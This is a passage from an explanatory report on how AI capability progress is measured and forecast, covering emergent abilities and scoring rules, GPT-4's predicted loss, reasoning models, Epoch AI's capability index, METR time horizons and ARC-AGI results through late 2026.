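Wei and colleagues say that a smaller model might gain the same ability from better data, so these sizes are not fixed thresholds. They also note that a test can hide gradual progress if it gives credit only for a perfect answer. On six of the tasks, small models were already assigning more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. Wei and colleagues still consider the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, partly because some multiple-choice tests also showed sudden gains.

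### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule explains much more. If an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^5.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Average tokens right, out of five | Chance that the whole answer is right |
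|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 77% |

The number of correct tokens rises steadily, but scores on a test that accepts only perfect answers would stay near zero until p passed 0.5 and then climb steeply. The size of the test also matters. At p = 0.3, the model gets about one answer in 400 completely right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

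Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model gets no credit if it assigns a probability of 30% to the right option and 31% to a wrong one, but full credit if those figures are reversed.

Schaeffer and colleagues first applied the argument to GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens they would have to change, add or remove to correct each one, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under the original scoring rule.

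Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, though this is less striking if most tasks use those rules. A more direct test supports the argument better. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

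Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, so p^5 is only an approximation. They also say they have not ruled out real emergent abilities. Their case is convincing for arithmetic, where they could examine the models' answers, but other sudden gains may have different causes.

### Changes that stay abrupt under smooth measures

The main reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, then compared the models' scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached it through larger size or longer training.

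On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. That figure applies only to this team's data and way of dividing text into tokens. On the two sets of exam questions, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues also used smooth measures, including the Brier score and the probability given to the correct option.

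The Brier score improved a little before the turning point, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues. A model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning which answer is right. More importantly, scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends sharply but doesn't jump. A forecast based only on models from before the bend would still fail.

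Some abilities may also require a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which GPT models process text. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network with too few layers cannot solve. Changing the scoring rule would not give that network the ability, though it is unclear how many everyday tasks have a similar minimum.

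Later experiments on small models suggest the same. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that the ability to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt appeared at about the same loss in models of nearly every size tested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the scoring rule explains some sudden abilities but not all. Researchers still cannot say in general which sudden changes in behavior come from a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

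### Attempts to predict new abilities

If most scores depended on loss in a simple way, developers could forecast them from small models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Sudden improvement was only one of the patterns on the other 28 tasks, where performance also worsened with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, or showed no trend.

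Even the shape of the trend varied between research projects. Scores on a commonsense quiz moved up and down in one project but followed a smooth curve in another. The two projects trained their models on some of the same text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. An ability may therefore seem to appear suddenly in one laboratory's tests and gradually in another's.

Better statistical methods have helped. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past scores of openly available models and uses it to predict their later scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. An average error this low is useful for planning, but it could still hide a few sudden jumps that the network predicted badly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses that problem more directly by forecasting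 when an ability will appear in an individual training run.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company did this by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The prediction was very accurate.

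The company also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecasts were good for most levels, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This success is weak evidence about sudden abilities. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, a smooth measure of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. The method also used only problems that each of the smaller models could solve at least once in many attempts, so it excluded the cases in which an ability seems to appear suddenly.

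OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, based on the odds rather than the outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

The published forecasts did not cover the exam results that made GPT-4 famous:

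| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 (about the 10th percentile) | 298 (about the 90th percentile) |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus BC, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Graduate Record Examination (GRE) writing, out of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard LeetCode programming problems solved, out of 45 | 0 | 3 |

The bar exam shows how much the choice of measurement scale matters. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, about a fifth of the maximum score, but this moved it past some 80% of test-takers because so many people score in that range. Human raters preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70% of 5,214 prompts, in a comparison that may be closer to ordinary use. This is a clear improvement, but it seems much smaller than the jump in bar exam rank.

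GPT-4's gains were broad, which is consistent with its long lead on Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or compute, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from greater scale and how much from better methods.

### "Sparks of AGI"

In the March 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, made the much bolder claim that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete version of an AGI system. They considered standard benchmarks a poor test because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training, so they invented tasks and examined the responses themselves.

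In the best-known example, Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. The result was crude but recognizable. They then removed the code that drew the horn, and GPT-4 put a horn back in the right place. Fox Business reported in *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* that Bubeck took the drawing as evidence that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn is. The researchers also gave GPT-4 tasks from mathematics, programming, medicine and law.

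In *The Sparks of AGI?* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the claim was too vague to test, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. His more serious objection was that OpenAI had kept the training data secret, so outsiders could not check the results for contamination. They also could not repeat the experiments exactly, because the Microsoft team had used an early version of GPT-4 that differed from the public one.

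The horn test is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that GPT-4 had memorized a drawing, since the model had to work with code that the researchers had altered. But the paper was largely a collection of examples that the researchers had chosen, and they admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. It had no fixed set of tasks or scoring rule, so readers can't calculate how often GPT-4 failed. The paper is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 had an unusually wide range of skills, but weak evidence about how close the model was to general intelligence. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 planned badly, and OpenAI's technical report says that it "does not learn from experience".

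### From lower loss to useful work

A scoring rule that gives credit only for perfect answers can mislead forecasters, but it often measures what users need. Someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish correctly in 36% of cases. At 99% per step, it will do so in 82%. A small and perhaps entirely predictable improvement in each step can therefore turn a system that needs supervision into one that usually works alone.

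GPT-3 and GPT-4 were therefore incremental in loss, the measure OpenAI could best predict, but closer to breakthroughs in what people could do with them. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide such changes. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow steadily for decades without indicating which technologies will come next.

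## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

For more than a year after GPT-4, OpenAI's new models improved on it only slightly. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that scored 143, and other developers soon released reasoning models of their own. Since then the best models have improved faster on several measures, although most of these measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

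### What o1 changed

Older language models could already write out their working when a user asked, and this helped the largest ones with math word problems. They had picked up the habit by predicting text that people had written. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning itself. It did not publish the full procedure, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later described how it trained a similar model, R1. The basic cycle is simple:

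1. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation to solve.
2. It makes several attempts, each with a long stretch of reasoning and a final answer.
3. The program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones.
4. Training makes the reasoning in the rewarded attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely.

If the model solves more problems when it checks a result or abandons a failing approach, training strengthens those habits. The model doesn't need examples of correct reasoning to learn them. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a broadly similar way, from the results of its own games.

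o1 also did more computation per answer. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so a model that answers a hard question in ten tokens has hardly any chance to work on it. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first. OpenAI reported that o1 became more accurate both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Developers therefore had two new ways to turn computing power into ability, in addition to larger pretraining runs.

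The effect on long tasks can be large. In the earlier example, a model finishes a 20-step job correctly 36% of the time. If it learned to notice and correct half of its mistakes, it would finish correctly 60% of the time, even without learning any new facts.

Epoch AI's scores give some idea of how much each change contributed. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as its ordinary chat model, V3, and released it less than a month later. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, so reasoning training and longer answers together added about 6.6 points. Adding more computation to a model that already reasons has helped less. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend longer on each answer, score 0.3 to 3 points higher than the ordinary versions.

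Larger pretraining runs still improved scores. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, was the company's largest model at the time and scored about 8 points higher than GPT-4o. But it scored 5 points lower than o1 and 4 points lower than o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model.

Google DeepMind's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, came out in January 2025 and scored 136.2, barely more than the 135.8 of the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released two weeks later. In March, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and took first place from o1, so Google DeepMind had caught up within about half a year of OpenAI's first reasoning models. It kept the lead for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3, which was already famous for its score on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Google DeepMind led again for about three weeks at the end of 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. Since it caught up,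 neither company has held a lead as long as OpenAI's with GPT-4.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can cover the whole period since GPT-4. The exams that challenged GPT-4 are too easy for current models, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many of the tests that now separate them. Epoch AI joins the benchmarks into one scale with an item response model, a method from educational testing that can compare people who answered different questions:

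P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ equals b, the expected score is 50%. The benchmark's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the score rises as ability passes the difficulty. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores. We can compare the abilities of two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Epoch AI used the same formula on individual questions for a separate index of mathematical ability.

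Suppose that two benchmarks have difficulties of 135 and 150, and that both have a discrimination of 0.2:

| Model's ability | Expected score, easier benchmark | Expected score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 99% | 88% |
| 170 | 99.9% | 98% |

Each model is 10 points more able than the last, but someone who followed only the easier benchmark would see a jump of 46 percentage points between the first two models and almost no progress after the third. The harder benchmark continues to separate the models.

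Within each benchmark, a gain of one point on the scale multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by e^a. In this invented example, a gain of 6 points makes the odds 3.3 times as high, and a gain of 14 points makes them 16 times as high. When the index rises in a straight line, the odds of success on any given benchmark therefore grow exponentially.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

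METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time a human needs for each task. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people finished in one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.

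Each AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time people need, β sets the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%. This is essentially the item response formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A curve through these two points gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. However, GPT-5 doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each task at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and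 had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work alone. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent. A typical long task might be debugging a complex program in which each repair reveals a new fault. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the focus on length by observing that AI systems often struggle more to string actions together than to carry out single steps.

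The people METR hires start each task without knowing the project. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, and someone who knew the project well might need much less time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon provides little direct evidence about performance in law or teaching.

### Whether the trend really became faster

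In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest curve was one straight line through the whole period. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line with one bend, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upward by different amounts. The most extreme, a hyperbola, would reach infinity on a particular date.

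A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores. It then added the next model and repeated the test. The main criterion was the average prediction error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve did best.

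The pair of separate lines predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index best overall, so Epoch AI concluded that reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend. Several of the upward curves predicted individual measures almost as well. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sharp break followed by a new constant rate.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change. The other three measures all depend largely on programming and mathematics, so they should not count as three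 independent confirmations of a faster trend.

Reasoning models may not fully explain the faster trend. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change in the ECI's trend to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the change in the trend of METR's horizon to October. The April date may come partly from the method, because a fitted line that bends but has no gaps must steepen before a sudden jump in scores. Developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computation per answer over the same few months, and the data are not enough to separate these causes.

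In an update based on data from September 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points more than the previous record, which was less than three months old. At the earlier rate of progress, that score would have come about ten months later. AI Impacts would not count this as a substantial discontinuity, because its threshold is ten years of progress.

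The steeper slope has mattered much more than the initial jump. If extended to November 2026, the two lines would be more than 21 points apart, and the jump would account for fewer than five of them.

### Why GPT-5 felt incremental

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users thought it a small step for a model with such a prominent name. Its ECI score was nearly 24 points higher than GPT-4's. At 6 points a year, a gain of that size would have taken four years, and it took less than two and a half. But several other reasoning models had come out in between:

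| Model | Release | ECI score | Reasoning trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
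| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line. It scored 2.5 points more than o3-pro, about two months of progress at the new rate, and came out two months later. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5. For someone who already used OpenAI's best model, the step to GPT-5 was therefore only about a third as large as the step to GPT-4, even though progress had become faster.

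GPT-5 scored about 21 points higher than GPT-4o, but many people who switched directly from one to the other may not have noticed a difference either. If a model already answers 98% of someone's everyday questions correctly, a much better model can improve only the other 2% of answers.

METR's results are similar. GPT-5's horizon was 49% longer than o3's and 25% longer than that of the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before but without "any very large jumps". He estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record.

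The latest scores are further above the trend line. Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, a score of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. The trend line was at 167.9 on the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so the model was about 6 points above it. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached 174 in April 2027, a little over five months later.

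This may be the start of another faster trend, but it is too early to tell. A score of 174 was at the very top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record. Epoch AI had also fitted the line to models released up to June, so the November value was an extrapolation. A high ECI score also does not guarantee good work in an office. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

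### One speedup each for OpenAI and Anthropic

The ECI's trend line follows the best model from any company, so it can hide changes within individual companies. OpenAI gained only 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then nearly 14 in the four months to o1. From o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it gained about 14 points a year.

Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with no pause like OpenAI's, and about 24 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5.2. Arguably, then, each company sped up once, OpenAI in late 2024 and Anthropic about a year later. On this view, the industry's trend combines separate events with different causes, and extrapolating from it assumes that more such events will follow.

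METR found a similar speedup at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI systems doing AI research. If so, the cause was quite different from that of OpenAI's speedup in 2024, and better models could speed up the research further. Outsiders can't check much of the case for this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

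Another explanation is Mythos, a family of larger models that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Mowshowitz argues that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterward, though that reading is plausible from public models alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. Anthropic's change would then resemble the arrival of reasoning models, with a jump and a moderately faster trend.

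OpenAI's newest scores are evidence that a company's progress can speed up more than once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174 roughly four months later. At 14 points a year, OpenAI would have gained about 5 points in that time instead of 13. But the recent gain depends mainly on one model, so it is too early to expect the faster rate to continue under AI Impacts' rule of waiting for a second large gain.

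### Scales without a natural unit

Calling one model a big leap and another a small increment requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius represents the same temperature difference anywhere on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property.

Doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves the ECI's predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 10 to every θ and b. The test results therefore can't determine the size of a point or where zero lies, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is one twentieth of the distance between those two models.

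This choice cannot create an acceleration by itself, because it stretches the whole graph evenly. The shape of the formula matters more, because a different function in place of σ could stretch the upper part of the scale more than the lower part and still reproduce the same benchmark scores. A straight line on the ECI would then become a curve. The finding that progress went from 6 points a year to 14 is meaningful on a scale tied to the odds of success, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself is growing 2.3 times as fast.

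Equal ratios of task length do not represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

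This correction may strengthen the case for acceleration. Working backward from o3's horizon of an hour and a half at Greenblatt's doubling times suggests that the best models passed 30 minutes around August 2024. Before then they were still in the easier range below 30 minutes, so progress in 2023 and early 2024 probably looks faster on METR's graph than it was.

The growth rate also seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes could then be anywhere from about one hour to more than five. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger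 people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they should and could change the doubling time as well.

The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for. When current models do well on a test, researchers tend to write a new one slightly beyond what those models can do. They also prefer tasks that a program can score, and such tasks suit reinforcement learning. The ECI and METR's horizon could therefore both have sped up because models became much better at one kind of task that both measures favor. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with this, though it is only one benchmark.

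Changing a test can also make its early and later results less comparable. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and models as old as GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes to their supporting software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, so the expansion probably did not distort the trend much.

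### Running out of long tasks

To locate a model's 50% horizon precisely, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, but most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond them, and small differences in the results can move that point a long way.

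Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the 2025 pace, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the model is a few months ahead of the trend. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's 50% horizon was slightly above the trend line and its 80% horizon was on it or slightly below. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

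METR responded in November 2026 with a broader set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, so those figures are less certain than the ones it timed.

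*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that progress continued exponentially on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months. That would be somewhat faster than Greenblatt's 135 days for 2025, but the 3.6-month figure is second-hand, and the new tasks make the two rates hard to compare.

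The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models still came closer than those from a year earlier, which had been clearly below METR's bar for this kind of task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

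While METR had too few long tasks to measure the horizons of new models, some forecasters estimated them from the models' ECI scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with OpenAI's and Google's records of their internal work. For September 2026, the ECI implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from requests that no system could have fulfilled, and horizons that start lower could still grow as fast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the faster trend on benchmarks may not have carried over fully to the companies' own work.

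## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to test learning of new tasks

The measures on which scores began rising faster after 2024 mostly test mathematics and programming, which developers train their models to do. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, began the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks that are new to it. Its two best-known results came from OpenAI's models. The benchmark's designers called o3's score in December 2024 a breakthrough and GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026 a step change.

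### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize foundation to run the benchmark. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the design of all three versions. Each puzzle in **ARC-AGI-1** shows a few pairs of colored grids, at most 30 cells on a side. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grids might contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, while in the second grids the inside of every closed outline has turned yellow. The rule would be to fill the closed outlines with yellow.

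A person can solve an average puzzle in about 30 seconds, using only simple ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help, and each provides too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. Chollet wanted to expose systems that had stored a lot of skill but could not adapt.

**ARC-AGI-2**, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Some puzzles require several steps in the right order, and others give a symbol a meaning that applies only in that puzzle. For example, a key at the edge of the grid might match each number of holes with a color, so the solver must count the holes in every shape and recolor it. The benchmark was meant to test how well the new reasoning models could handle rules that interact. People take about five minutes per puzzle.

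**ARC-AGI-3**, from March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels of a game combine what earlier ones introduced. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen.

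A grid puzzle presents all the information at the start, so it cannot test whether a system explores well or can find a goal for itself. ARC Prize made the games to test these abilities. Its designers left out letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked the games for overlap, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published only 25 games and made the 110 hidden ones harder and deliberately different.

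### o3's score on version 1

Ordinary language models did very badly on version 1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on 100 hidden puzzles and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that these runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5.

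Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". He thought earlier models could only retrieve and apply stored patterns, while o3 seemed to search through many possible lines of reasoning and combine stored pieces in new ways. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was permitted, but ARC Prize had no version trained without the puzzles for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much this training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released four months later was a different model.

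The size of o3's jump depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. OpenAI's general models had gained 5 points in four years. At that rate, a score of 75.7% would have been about 57 years away, well beyond AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. But programs written specially for ARC had been improving much faster. The best contest entry scored about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024, and on that trend o3's score came less than three years early. A large combination of contest programs could reach 81%, more than o3's cheaper run, though on a different hidden set. o3 was new mainly because a model that also wrote software and solved mathematics problems could do what had previously required a specialized program.

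### How models caught up on version 2

Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on version 2. The released o3 scored about 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. By December 2025 the best scores were between 40% and 50%, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Version 1 no longer separates the leading models, since ten models on ARC Prize's list all score 98.5%.

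ARC Prize doubts that all of this progress came from better reasoning on new tasks. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover so many possible rules that the hidden puzzles are no longer very new. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company interview discussed in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

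ARC Prize's evidence is indirect. ARC stores colors as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on a version 2 puzzle, it matched the numbers to the correct colors in its reasoning, although its instructions neither mentioned ARC nor explained the code. The model had almost certainly seen a good deal of ARC material in training. The color matching shows that it knew the format, but not that its score depended on practice with similar puzzles.

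A low score can be misleading too. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. That is more than four times o3's score on a different set of puzzles, but few people would call the program more intelligent than o3.

### From under 1% to 100% on version 3

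When ARC Prize released version 3, the best general model scored half a percent. Less than six months later, the benchmark was saturated:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on version 3 |
|---|---|---|
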